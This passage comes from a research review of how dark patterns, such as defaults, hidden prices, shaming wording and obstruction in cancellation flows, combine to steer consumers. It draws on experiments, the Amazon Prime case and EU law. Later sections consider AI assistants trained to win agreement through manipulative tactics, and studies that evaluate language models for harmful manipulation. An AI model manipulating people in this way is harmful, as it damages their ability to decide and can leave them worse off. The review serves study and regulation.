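| Shaming wording | To decline, people had to say that they didn't care about protecting their data |
| Recommendation label | "Accept (recommended)" |
| Default | "Accept" was already selected |
| Extra steps to decline | "Other options" replaced "Decline" |

In the version with extra steps, the researchers randomly split the people who chose "Other options" again. Some got a simple yes-or-no question, while others had to wait through two screens about identity theft with 15-second timers.

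Hiding the price and requiring extra steps to decline were among the most effective tactics. The popularity claim and the shaming wording had moderate effects, and Luguri and Strahilevitz found no significant effect for the scarcity wording or the recommendation label. These effects are averages; the popularity claim's, for example, is taken over four sets of buttons, three of which contain another tactic.

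The null results do not rule out real effects. About 750 people saw each wording and 940 saw each set of buttons, so comparing two wordings or two sets of buttons gives a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a label that gained 2 or 3 points, a gain that would be valuable to a company with millions of customers. The scarcity message also combined two tactics. It congratulated people on being selected before it introduced the countdown, and it put them in a significantly better mood than the plain wording did. If the congratulations pleased some people and the countdown put others off, the two effects could have cancelled out.

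Hidden information also improved people's mood, perhaps because many of them never noticed the price. The tactic had a large effect without applying any pressure. It may also help explain the experiment's most quoted result, that people barely reacted to a price more than four times as high. A fifth of the participants could see the price only in small grey print and may have missed it.

#### Did the pairs add up?

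Of the 20 versions, one had no tactics, seven had one and twelve had two. Each pair can therefore be tested for additivity by comparing the acceptance rates with neither tactic, each tactic alone and both together.

Each version had only about 190 participants, too few to measure the interaction for any one pair precisely. With an overall acceptance rate of about 18.5 percent, the margin of error for that interaction is about 11 points. For example, if 14 percent of people accepted on the plain screen, and a default added 3 points and a popularity claim added 7, the additive prediction for the pair would be 24 percent. Any observed rate from 13 to 35 percent would be compatible with that prediction. That range runs from slightly worse than the plain screen to a gain about twice the sum of the two separate gains.

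Pooling the pairs helps only a little. All twelve two-tactic versions could be compared with the seven single-tactic versions and the plain screen to test whether pairs generally have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their tactics' separate effects. The margin of error would still be about 7 points, mostly because every estimate of an interaction depends on the plain screen's rate and only a twentieth of the participants saw that screen. Experimenters who want to measure combinations would get more precise estimates by assigning far more people to the plain version.

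Strahilevitz's slides give a p-value comparing each version with the plain one, which tests whether a combination works better than no tactics. With 190 people in each group, a version has to gain 7 or 8 percentage points to be statistically significant. If two tactics gain 5 points each and their effects simply add, the pair gains 10 points and will often be significant, while each tactic alone usually will not. A reader who saw a significant result for the pair but not for either tactic alone might think that the tactics worked only together, even though their effects had just added.

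### Accepting by mistake

After they had made their choice, about half of the participants in the second experiment were asked another question: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Anyone who wanted to refuse had to answer "No" to a double negative. Of those asked, 33.4 percent answered "Yes". When the researchers asked these people whether they had accepted the plan, only half knew that they had, and the other 310 did not.

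Of the people who saw the trick question, 16.7 percent knowingly accepted, slightly below the roughly 18.5 percent who accepted when asked the ordinary question. So the trick question seems to have persuaded hardly anyone. It roughly doubled the acceptance rate by getting people to press the wrong button.

A choice rate doesn't distinguish people persuaded by a popularity claim from people who misread a button. If a company adds a trick question to a popularity claim, the total may rise by the sum of the two effects even though only the popularity claim changed people's minds. Researchers can easily separate the two groups by asking people afterwards what they think they chose. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people who spent longer on the trick question were less willing to take part in further research, so some of those who took the time to work it out may have resented it.

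### Eight combinations on cookie banners

In a smaller experiment from the Netherlands, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, 2021) asked 228 people in Britain for their first impressions of eight news websites. Each site first showed a request for permission to track the visitor. The requests used every combination of three dark patterns: a preselected "Agree", a blue "Agree" button and an extra step before the visitor could refuse.

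The agreement rate was 93.8 percent, and only nine of the 228 participants (4 percent) gave different answers on different sites. The estimates of what the three patterns did depend almost entirely on those nine people. The extra step, for example, could have had any effect from halving the odds of agreeing to making them 18 times as high. The experiment cannot show how the patterns combine, because agreement was so high that they had little room to increase it.

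The researchers then reversed the patterns to favour refusal and repeated the experiment with 255 new people. Agreement fell to 53.2 percent, and 36.1 percent of participants now varied their answers. A preselected "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusing, and an extra step before agreeing multiplied them by about two and a half. The colour of the button made no noticeable difference.

Graßl and colleagues estimated one effect for each pattern and left out the interactions, which they considered more speculative. Their model therefore assumes that each pattern multiplies the odds of agreeing by a fixed factor. For someone with an even chance of agreeing to a plain request, the default alone would cut that chance to 32 percent and the extra step alone to 28 percent. The model predicts 15 percent for the two together, whereas adding the two drops in percentage points predicts less than 10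 percent. The researchers did not test which prediction is closer. A proper test would have required a different set-up, because each combination appeared on only one website. For example, the request with all three patterns was always on a site called Webmag, so an apparent interaction could have come from Webmag's design.

The fall from 93.8 to 53.2 percent is hard to explain by the patterns' separate effects. By a rough calculation, if the plain request had still drawn 94 percent agreement, the estimated effects would have lowered the average across the eight sites to about 85 percent, well above the observed 53.2. The patterns on some sites probably changed how people responded on others. Someone who finds "Do Not Agree" already selected on one request may realise that refusing is easy, and then refuse a plain one too. An experiment that shows every combination to the same people can't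 easily separate this carry-over from the effect of the current screen.

The second experiment also gives some support to the idea that people were clicking from habit. Participants misremembered 15.3 percent of their choices, compared with 2.6 percent in the first experiment, where they nearly always agreed and so could usually be right by assuming they had. Obstruction made people feel slightly more in control of their data in both experiments, although Graßl and colleagues had expected the opposite. The button that led to the extra step read "Manage options", which may explain the result. On the identity-theft screens, obstruction was associated with feeling less in control, so the wording of the extra step may matter more than the step itself.

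### Preselection, shaming and disguised adverts

*Different Ways to Deceive* (Löschner and Pannasch, 2024), from the Technical University of Dresden, tested three dark patterns separately and all at once. The 79 participants, mostly students, did two tasks as quickly and accurately as they could. They sorted items in a newsfeed into news and advertising, and answered pop-ups asking whether they wanted to read another article. The newsfeed sometimes contained adverts disguised as articles. The pop-ups sometimes had an answer already selected, or made people say "I hate news" to decline. Everyone went through five conditions in random order: no dark patterns, each pattern alone, and all three together.

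In the newsfeed, disguised adverts alone caused significantly more errors than no dark patterns. They also caused more errors than disguised adverts combined with shaming and preselection in the pop-ups, and this combination did not differ significantly from having no dark patterns. So adding the pop-up patterns apparently made people better at spotting the adverts. In the pop-ups, the error rate with all three patterns differed significantly from the rate with shaming alone, but not from the rate with preselection alone.

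People seem to have dealt with pop-ups faster than usual when an answer was preselected or when the wording was shaming, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case. Disguised adverts slowed them, even though the adverts were not in the pop-ups. If these three effects simply added, they would roughly cancel or leave people a little faster. With all three patterns together, people were slower than usual by nearly 0.6 standard deviations.

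One explanation is that several oddities at once made people more careful, so they took longer over the pop-ups and spotted more of the adverts. Some researchers blame this kind of scrutiny for the failure of combined adverts, and this experiment at least measured the time people took. Löschner and Pannasch also suggest that a dark pattern in one situation may influence behaviour in another. They did not find that participants felt more manipulated or had stronger negative emotions in any condition, so if people became wary, they did not report it.

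The experiment has limits beyond its size. The disguised adverts belonged to one task and the other two patterns to a second, so the three mostly did not act on the same decision. Participants were also trying to follow instructions accurately, which probably made them more watchful than someone who only wants to read the news. The abstract's summary, that the combination both enhanced and attenuated the effects, is fair, since the direction depended on the task and the measure.

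### Emotion, personality and haste

The European Commission sponsored a much larger experiment for its 2022 *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*. In *Testing for Manipulation*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues describe how 7,430 people in six countries chose between two entertainment packages. The packages were identical except that one was cheaper and passed the buyer's data to a third party. The researchers had first asked participants how much money they would want in exchange for their data protection, and set the discount below that amount. Anyone who took the cheaper package thus contradicted their stated preference.

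The experiment tested three dark patterns, all favouring the cheaper package. One hid some of the information behind three dots. Another used an emotional message that played on fear of regret. The third combined this message with a picture matched to the participant's personality, with different pictures for extroverts and introverts. This third pattern was a combination of tactics, but the study had the same gap as Knishinsky's beef experiment, because nobody saw the personalised picture without the emotional message.

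| Dark pattern | Effect when paid to explain the choice | Effect when paid to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 25.5 | 11.8 |
| Emotional message | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| Emotional message and personalised picture | 20.5 | 11.2 |

Adding the picture to the message increased inconsistent choices by a further 8 percent of a standard deviation among people who took their time, and by about 3 percent among those who hurried. With 16 groups of about 460 people each, a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 13 percent of a standard deviation, so the picture may have added nothing. Even a clear gain would show only that the picture and message together had a larger effect than the message alone.

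The article's estimates of consumers' financial losses are too high. Bogliacino and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of extra inconsistency costs consumers 0.9 percent, and that the emotional message costs them 11.25 percent. The second figure is 0.9 times 12.5, which treats an effect of 12.5 percent of a standard deviation as 12.5 percentage points. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice is at most 50 percentage points, so the effect is at most about 6 percentage points, and the loss by the same method is less than 6 percent.

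The researchers fully crossed the dark patterns with haste, which makes this the more informative combination in the experiment. They created haste by rewarding quick answers, whereas sellers use countdown timers. Haste alone made people much more inconsistent, with rates of up to 45 percent. The dark patterns still worked on people in a hurry, but their effects were only about half to two-thirds as large. This suggests that the effects of haste and dark patterns overlap, since hiding information does less to someone who was not going to read it anyway. The threshold model alone would predict larger effects under haste, because haste had moved people towards the middle of the curve, where the same push changes more choices.

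The comparison doesn't isolate time pressure, though, because the people who were not in a hurry had to explain their choice and were paid for it, which may have made them unusually thoughtful. Ordinary shoppers probably fall between the two groups. A version with no reward for either speed or explanation would have shown how much of the gap came from each.

Participants in some groups also saw a summary of their choice and had to confirm it, which the researchers hoped would give them time to reconsider. This had no significant effect. UOC's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union*, a university news article about the Commission's study, reports that consumers have grown used to such practices and are not very good at spotting them. If so, they may click through an extra confirmation screen without reconsidering their choice.

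### Predictable direction, unpredictable size

Schaffner and colleagues reach similar conclusions from the wider experimental literature. Experimenters agree that dark patterns significantly alter behaviour, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and most outside attempts to reduce it have failed. This agreement is about dark patterns compared with ordinary designs, so it doesn't show whether two patterns together have a larger or smaller effect than their separate effects would predict.

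This variation in size makes it hard to predict the effect of a combination from published results. On a cookie banner, a default set to agree had no measurable effect when nearly everyone was already agreeing, while a default set to refuse doubled the odds of refusal. A recommendation label had no detectable effect in one experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, but in their other experiment it was part of a screen that more than doubled enrolment. To predict the combined effect of the backup screen's default, label and popularity claim, a researcher would first have to measure each of them on that screen, with the same offer and the same kind of customer.

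## Evidence from live websites and enforcement cases

Live websites have the real offers and customers that online experiments can only imitate. Visitors are usually busy with something else, and they live with the results of their choices. But outsiders studying a live site rarely have a control group, because only the owner can decide who sees which screen. Researchers studying cookie banners avoided this problem by replacing the banners in people's own browsers.

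### Cookie banners during ordinary browsing

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) paid Americans to install a browser extension that showed its own cookie banner the first time they visited a site. The extension chose one of six designs at random and tried to pass the person's answer on to the site, so the choice had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, then browsed as usual for a week. The main analysis covers 563 people and about 23,700 choices.

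The extension drew a new design for every person and site. This avoids a problem in the experiment by Graßl and colleagues, where each combination of tactics appeared on only one website.

The baseline banner listed "settings" first, then "accept all" and "reject all", in the same colour. People accepted all cookies on 65 percent of visits to the assigned sites and 61 percent of visits during ordinary browsing. The table shows, in percentage points, how the other designs changed their choices during ordinary browsing.

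| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Accept" on top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" on top, other options grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Accept" on top, "reject" hidden in settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Reject" on top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Reject" on top, "accept" hidden in settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |

Hiding an option behind a click had by far the largest effect. Hiding "reject" cut rejections by about two-thirds, and hiding "accept" cut acceptances by 70 percent. The order and colour of the buttons mattered much less. On the assigned sites, hiding "reject" lowered rejections by 17.8 percentage points, nearly twice the drop in ordinary browsing. The proportional drops were similar because more people rejected cookies on the assigned sites to begin with.

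The cookie banner that put "accept" on top and hid "reject" had 9.3 percentage points fewer rejections than the one that only put "accept" on top. Closing the banner rose by 6 points, while acceptance rose by just 1.7, which could be chance. On most American sites, closing the banner leaves tracking on, yet 52.2 percent of participants believed that it rejected cookies. Counting only clicks on "accept" would therefore miss most of the effect of hiding "reject".

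The experiment shows less about combinations. Two of the banners combined tactics that favour acceptance, but nobody saw grey buttons or a hidden "reject" without also seeing "accept" on top, so each pair lacks one of the four rates needed to calculate an interaction. When "accept" was already on top, greying out the other options had no detectable effect on acceptance, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 percentage points lower to 1.5 higher. Colour may not matter on these banners, or the people it would have influenced may already have accepted because of the button order.

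Farronato and colleagues also tested whether frequent banners wear people down, which could make tactics reinforce each other. Some participants saw a banner at most every ten minutes and others at most every hour. Acceptance was 0.9 percentage points higher in the ten-minute group, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher. The researchers describe their null results on fatigue as precise, but that interval includes effects larger than any the visual changes produced.

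People willing to install an extension that records their browsing may also mind tracking less than others. In the newest version of the paper, Lin (2026) reports the same results and adds a follow-up survey, in which the participants' attitudes to privacy were similar to those of a separate American sample and a European sample. This suggests that the participants' privacy preferences were not unusual, but the survey did not test whether the other two groups would react to the banners in the same way.

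Farronato and colleagues also estimated that the best banner for users would show every option and treat closing the banner as acceptance, because most people accept when nothing steers them. Although that default favours the website, they estimate it would leave users $0.60 a week better off than current American practice. Choosing once for all sites in the browser's settings would be worth $3.70 a week more than the best banner, mainly because it saves time. Both estimates assume that a banner's nuisance is proportional to the time people spend on it.

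### What crawls can count

An automated crawl can cover thousands of sites but records only what is on the screen. Mathur and colleagues built a program that put products in the basket and went on to the checkout, as a shopper would. It then grouped similar pieces of text for the researchers to inspect. They found that popular shops were more likely to use dark patterns, and they identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with tools for adding them.

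Their data contained 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites. Only 564 of these were additional to the first one on each site, so at most 45 percent of the sites can have had more than one. ICPEN's inspectors, who could also notice colours and layouts, put the same share at nearly nine in ten for subscription sellers in 2024. Estimates of how often tactics occur together therefore depend heavily on who checks the sites and which sites they check.

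Even a perfect count of the shops that combine two tactics would not show what share of customers changed their minds because of the combination. Suppose 30 percent of shops use a preselected option and 20 percent use a popularity claim. If shops chose them independently, 6 percent would have both. A crawl that found both at 12 percent would show that shops tend to use the two together. That could be because shops tested the pair and found that it sells, because one supplier offers both in a single package, or because large shops use more tactics of every kind.

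In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues collected 680 consent pop-ups from popular British sites and judged that only 11.8 percent met minimal requirements based on European law. They tested the effects of such designs separately, in an experiment with 40 people. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

### Cancelling Amazon Prime

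The best-documented case of small obstacles spread over several screens is the process for cancelling Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes free delivery. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had signed up millions of people without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

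According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law*, the complaint said that cancelling Prime involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, while joining took one or two clicks. Vice reported that a button labelled "End Membership" only took people to the start of the cancellation process. An Amazon spokesperson told Vice that the FTC's claims were false.

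Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2025), in *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"*, reconstructed the screens from the complaint and labelled the dark patterns on each. The first page showed customers how much they had used Prime and how many days of benefits they had left. It offered three main choices: "Keep My Benefits", "Remind Me Later" and "Continue to Cancel". Anyone who chose either of the first two left the process and had to start again to cancel. The second page advertised savings from switching to annual payment, appealed to students and others with less money, and offered similar choices.

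Some patterns, such as the prominent reminder button, were visible on a single page. But someone checking one screenshot at a time could easily miss the obstruction, which became clear only across the whole sequence because any one page could pass for an ordinary request to confirm.

Gray and colleagues also write that the patterns amplified one another. This is an expert judgement based on screenshots, without data on what customers did. They show that several tactics pushed in the same direction at the same time, but they could not compare the full process with a version that lacked some of them.

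The only public figure for the effect comes from Vice, which cites internal documents obtained by the news site Insider. According to the documents, Prime cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced Iliad. Small losses on each page could produce this drop. If 1,000 people set out to cancel and each of four pages stops 3.7 percent of those who reach it, 860 finish. A reviewer who looked at only one page would see about 96 percent of people get through and might call the page harmless.

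The 14 percent figure comes from comparing cancellations before and after the change, so other events may have contributed. It also includes both people who gave up and people who saw a benefit they had forgotten and were glad to stay. Others may have stopped because they thought they had finished cancelling. MLex's *US FTC files trial brief in 'dark patterns' case against Amazon* (2025) reports the FTC's claim that the process misled some customers into believing they had cancelled.

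#### The internal evidence and the settlement

The FTC could demand documents that researchers never see. Its original complaint (FTC, 2023) alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed, avoided and undid changes that they knew would reduce the number of people signed up without their consent, because the changes would also hurt profits. The FTC later unredacted passages that quote a draft memo warning that "clarifying" enrolment would cause a "shock" to business performance. If the allegation is right, Amazon had good reason to think its sign-up screens as a whole had a large effect. The memo does not show how much any one feature contributed.

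Amazon and the FTC settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a jury trial that the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says was expected to last 30 days. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds. Neither the company nor the two executives in the settlement admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

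In its announcement, the FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, which works out at about $43 each. The estimate covers both the sign-up and cancellation screens, so it does not measure the effect of Iliad alone. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime, in place of one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and an easy way to cancel by the same method customers used to join.

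### Judging a whole design in law

Under American deception law, the FTC and the courts judge an advert or screen by its net impression, meaning what a reasonable consumer would take from the whole of it. The FTC therefore did not have to work out what each button contributed. A true statement in small print does not excuse a screen whose headline and layout mislead people.

Suppose the backup screen had a large "free" button with the $5 monthly price in pale text underneath. If customers came away thinking the plan was free, the seller could not defend the screen by showing that each sentence was accurate. A researcher can find out what customers thought by asking them.

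A 2024 ruling in the Amazon case used similar reasoning about disclosures. Ballard Spahr (2024), another law firm, reports that Judge Chun considered the disclosures alongside everything else on the screen, including the contrast between a "prominent" button for joining and a "comparatively inconspicuous" link for declining. The FTC also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. This requirement covers obstruction without deception, since a customer can understand every page of a cancellation process and still give up.

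The net impression test requires a misleading impression, so it would not cover a combination of a default, a label and a true popularity claim that doubled sales but left everyone correctly informed. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by banning interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act's preamble includes designs that have this effect even if nobody intended it, so in principle a combination could break the rule even if none of its parts would on its own.

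The act does not say how large a distortion must be to count as material. It also applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices that the EU's older consumer or data protection laws already cover. The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns in consumer services more widely. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no duties under it yet.

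Officials rarely measure effects themselves. Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, examined seven European and American cases and inferred that investigators in all of them relied on experts inspecting the screens. Two French decisions also cited research on users. In the Facebook decision, the regulator cited Nouwens and colleagues' 40-person experiment and gave the increase in consent as 23.1 percent. Farronato and colleagues, with 14 times as many people, found that a similar change raised acceptance by only 5 to 8 points. The regulator's argument that refusing should be as easy as accepting does not depend on which figure is right, but a fine based on the number of people affected would depend on it.

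### The tests that companies run

Companies could answer many of these questions with their own A/B tests. Detecting the 2-point interaction in the earlier invented experiment would take about 44,000 people, and a shop with a million visitors a month could reach that number in two days. The shop could also follow customers for months to see how many used what they had bought, complained or asked for a refund. Those records would help distinguish people who were glad to have been persuaded from people who never wanted the product.

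Routine tests may still not show whether tactics strengthen each other, because designers often test one change at a time and keep whatever wins. In the invented experiment, a company might first add tactic A and see acceptance rise from 11 to 16 percent, then add B and see it rise to 25 percent. The company would credit B with 9 points, although B alone adds only 7. Nobody there would know that the two tactics together had more than the sum of their separate effects, because no customer saw B without A, a condition also missing from the cookie experiment.

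Outsiders seldom see even these partial results. The results are commercially valuable, and a test showing that a clearer screen loses customers could become evidence that the company knew its old screen was misleading. Regulators can demand internal records, but Gunawan and colleagues note that legal procedure often requires regulators to destroy the evidence afterwards. They suggest that regulators release case evidence to researchers where the law allows. Publishing the four choice rates for a pair of tactics, with the number of people in each group, would not identify any customer.

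## Tests that separate helpful influence from manipulation

Two combinations of tactics can each double sales of the same plan but differ in whether most of the added buyers benefit from it. Suppose 1,000 people see an offer for a plan that would benefit 300 of them and be a waste of money for the other 700. On a plain screen, 90 of the 300 and 35 of the 700 accept. Combination X raises these numbers to 200 and 50, and combination Y raises them to 110 and 140.

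| Screen | Accept, of 300 who would benefit | Accept, of 700 who would not | Choice rate | Mistaken choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 35 | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| Combination X | 200 | 50 | 25% | 15% |
| Combination Y | 110 | 140 | 25% | 33% |

The last column counts everyone who declined a plan that would have helped them or accepted one that didn't. With X, 110 more people who benefit accept the plan, as do 15 more who don't benefit. With Y, those numbers are 20 and 105. Both increase acceptance by 125 people, so an experiment that records only acceptance can't distinguish them, however many people take part.

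The last column also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If paying for a useless plan were more than about seven times as bad as going without a useful one, even X would do more harm than good. For a $5-a-month backup plan, going without a useful plan seems more likely to be the worse mistake, since it can mean losing years of photographs.

Some tactics may work equally well on both groups. In the threshold model, if a tactic raised everyone's inclination by the same amount and doubled total acceptance, about 154 people who benefit from the plan and 96 who don't would accept it. That is 64 more who benefit and 61 more who don't, and the share of mistaken choices would hardly change, at 24.2 percent. A preselected option might work like this, because it contains no information about whom the plan suits. X has to do something more, such as helping people see that they need the plan.

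### What makes influence manipulative

Many philosophers define manipulation by how it works rather than by whether its target ends up better or worse off. Their accounts differ on whether a combination of tactics can be manipulative when none of them would be alone.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. A combination of tactics can meet this definition even when none of them does alone, because one tactic may distract people from another that they would otherwise have noticed. The definition fits open pressure less well, since someone who gives in on the sixth screen of a cancellation process may know exactly what the company is doing.

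Robert Noggle's account covers open pressure better. He argues that a manipulator influences people by inducing a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. Wording that shames customers for declining a backup plan qualifies, even though they can all read it, because declining is nothing to feel guilty about. Two true statements can also produce a false belief together. A company may label the plan "Recommended" because its own staff recommend it, and may also truthfully say that most new customers add it. A customer who reads both lines may conclude that most customers recommend the plan, although nobody has asked them whether they do.

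Michael Klenk looks at the influencer instead, and argues that a manipulator wants the influence to work but doesn't care whether it reveals any good reason to go along with it. A seller might choose a popularity claim because it is informative and a "recommended" label because an independent adviser did recommend the plan, then test ten arrangements of the two and keep whichever sells most. This seller cared whether each tactic gave buyers a good reason to choose the plan, but not whether the arrangement did.

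Under Klenk's account, many screens that companies have chosen by A/B testing would count as manipulative, including X if its designer kept it only because it increased sales. Some readers will find that too strict, since X mostly helps people. But the account suits AI assistants, because a developer can train a model to win agreement without anyone choosing, or even knowing, which tactics it will use.

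#### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, draw on all three accounts and on an earlier taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues. They distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide, and they hold that every manipulation attempt causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against that person's interests.

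Process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. X would do process harm if it relied on an invented popularity figure, even though most people ended up better off. If every line in Y were true, visible and easy to understand, people could still make poor choices without being manipulated. A combination of tactics can also cause outcome harm that none of them would cause alone.

Akbulut and colleagues estimate process harm from how often an AI model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm from how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. Because honest persuasion can also change people's minds, they call the second measure "persuasive efficacy". Like a choice rate, this measure would give X and Y the same score.

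#### Significant harm in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that used combination Y to sell the $5 plan might fall outside the ban, because a customer who didn't need the plan would lose only $60 a year. Among a million customers, Y would add 105,000 such buyers, who would together waste $6.3 million a year. The article also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up these losses.

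Akbulut and colleagues likewise point out that small harms to individuals can be large for society. This is one reason they test for harm below the Act's threshold. Another is that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment.

Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, argues that European consumer law instead judges these designs by whether consumers can still make autonomous decisions. Brenncke's six kinds of violation include deception, added friction and presenting options in a way that isn't neutral. The Digital Services Act fits this reading, since its ban does not depend on financial loss. A platform could therefore break that act with a design that leaves most customers better off, while an AI assistant could comply with Article 5 even if it left most of its customers slightly worse off.

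### Choosing a measure

Researchers have often called designs dark patterns without agreeing on what is wrong with them. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from academic papers, laws and official reports, and 10 mentioned neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. They recommend that researchers first decide which value is at stake and then choose a measure that fits it.

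Researchers could measure harm to a person's welfare by money lost, effort wasted or the share of people who didn't get what they wanted. For society's welfare, they could measure trust in the market, which falls when bad experiences make shoppers suspicious of honest sellers too. For autonomy, they could ask whether people knew their alternatives and felt able to choose them. To test compliance with a particular rule, they may only need to check the screen against it.

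Researchers also have to decide how large an effect must be for a design to count as manipulative. Luguri and Strahilevitz propose calling a design a dark pattern if it more than doubles acceptance. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar explain that above this threshold, any given acceptance is more likely than not to have resulted from the design. X and Y both exactly double acceptance, so one more sale would put either above the threshold. The rule is a reasonable way to decide whether a design caused a purchase, but not whether the purchase was a mistake.

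Five tests come closer to answering that question. Each can misclassify some designs in both directions.

| Test | Manipulation it could miss | Honest influence it could condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Does the choice survive disclosure of the tactic? | A false belief that the disclosure doesn't correct | Good advice that people resent once told it was meant to persuade |
| Does it match a preference measured beforehand? | Deception that happens to steer people to what they wanted | New facts that give someone a reason to change their mind |
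| Does it respond to price and quality? | A lie about quality that people weigh carefully | An offer so cheap that a higher price hardly matters |
| Do people remember it and not regret it? | A buyer who never discovers the deception | Sensible insurance that turned out not to be needed |
| Did people feel free to refuse? | A preselected option that nobody noticed | A true warning that is alarming to read |

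### Checking choices against a known preference

*The transaction test* (Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, 2026), the final version of their European study of entertainment packages, turns the second test in the table into a general method. A choice is inconsistent if someone pays more for a feature than it is worth to them, or turns it down at a price below its worth to them. A design fails the test if it produces more inconsistent choices than a plain design.

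Tests for manipulation need a plain design for comparison. In the European study, 37.8 percent of choices were inconsistent even when people saw a plain screen and had time to think. Treating every inconsistent choice as evidence of manipulation would have wrongly counted hundreds of people in that group as manipulated.

A design can also pass the test while hurting many people, because the test adds gains and losses together. The researchers describe a market in which a new offer would suit most customers, but habit keeps them on their old plan. Making the new offer the default would reduce inconsistent choices overall, even though it would put some people on a plan they value less. The researchers see this as an advantage of the test, since a regulator who judged the default only by its effect on sales would block a design that helps most people. The equal push described earlier would also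 pass, even though it sells a useless plan to 61 more people in every thousand.

#### Assigned values

Stated preferences are an uncertain benchmark because people may misjudge how much they care about their data or change their minds. In a second experiment, with 409 people in Italy, Bogliacino and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the values at random. Each participant learned how many points every feature was worth and earned the value of the chosen package minus its price. The package with data protection always earned the participant more.

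One group saw three dots in place of the data terms and had to click to read them. Two other groups saw a design that combined a tag reading "Selected for you!", a coloured button and a highlighted feature. The design favoured the worse package for one of these groups and the better package for the other.

| Screen | People | Chose the worse package | Average earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
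| Plain | 99 | 36% | 4.1 |
| Data terms hidden | 100 | 79% | 2.9 |
| Combined design, favouring the worse package | 103 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Combined design, favouring the better package | 107 | 21% | slightly above 4.1 |

The combined design moved choices by 17 percentage points in one direction and 16 in the other. The two versions would get similar results on a test of effectiveness, but only the one that left people worse off fails the transaction test.

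The manipulative technique differed somewhat between the two versions, though Bogliacino and colleagues describe it as the same. The harmful version highlighted the price, and the helpful one highlighted data protection, the feature that made its package worth more. Drawing attention to the most relevant fact is close to giving someone a reason. Both versions used the same tag and coloured button, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from them, because nobody saw them without the highlighting.

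The helpful version also had no detectable effect on earnings, despite the fall in mistakes. If each mistake lowered earnings by about 2.6 points, as in the group with hidden terms, 15 fewer mistakes per 100 people should have raised average earnings by about 0.4 points. The researchers estimated a gain of 0.04 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.4 to +0.5. The helpful version may have mainly prevented mistakes that had little effect on earnings, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the gain.

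An earlier version of the paper reports a different second experiment, in which 120 people in Paris chose between lotteries. Bogliacino and colleagues found out which lotteries each person preferred, then steered them towards the ones they had rejected. A coloured button raised inconsistent choices by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding the words "I want to choose this" to the button brought the increase to 5.7 points. Nobody saw the words without the coloured button, so the experiment can't show whether the two reinforced each other.

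Each person made 16 choices. On plain screens, inconsistent choices fell from 41 percent in the first half to 33 percent in the second. With the button and words together, they fell only from 44 to 41 percent. The researchers conclude that the tactics interfered with learning, which would matter for anyone who uses the same shop every week. However, the growth in the tactics' effect between the two halves was only about as large as its standard error.

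#### An assigned goal

Another solution is to give people a goal. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, asked Americans to sign up for a realistic but fake video-streaming service. The sign-up process included six choices about privacy, such as whether to allow personalised adverts. The researchers told half the participants to choose as they normally would and the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible. The University of Chicago Law School puts the sample at more than 1,700, while the university's Department of Computer Science, in *Designed to Deceive*, puts it at more than 1,500.

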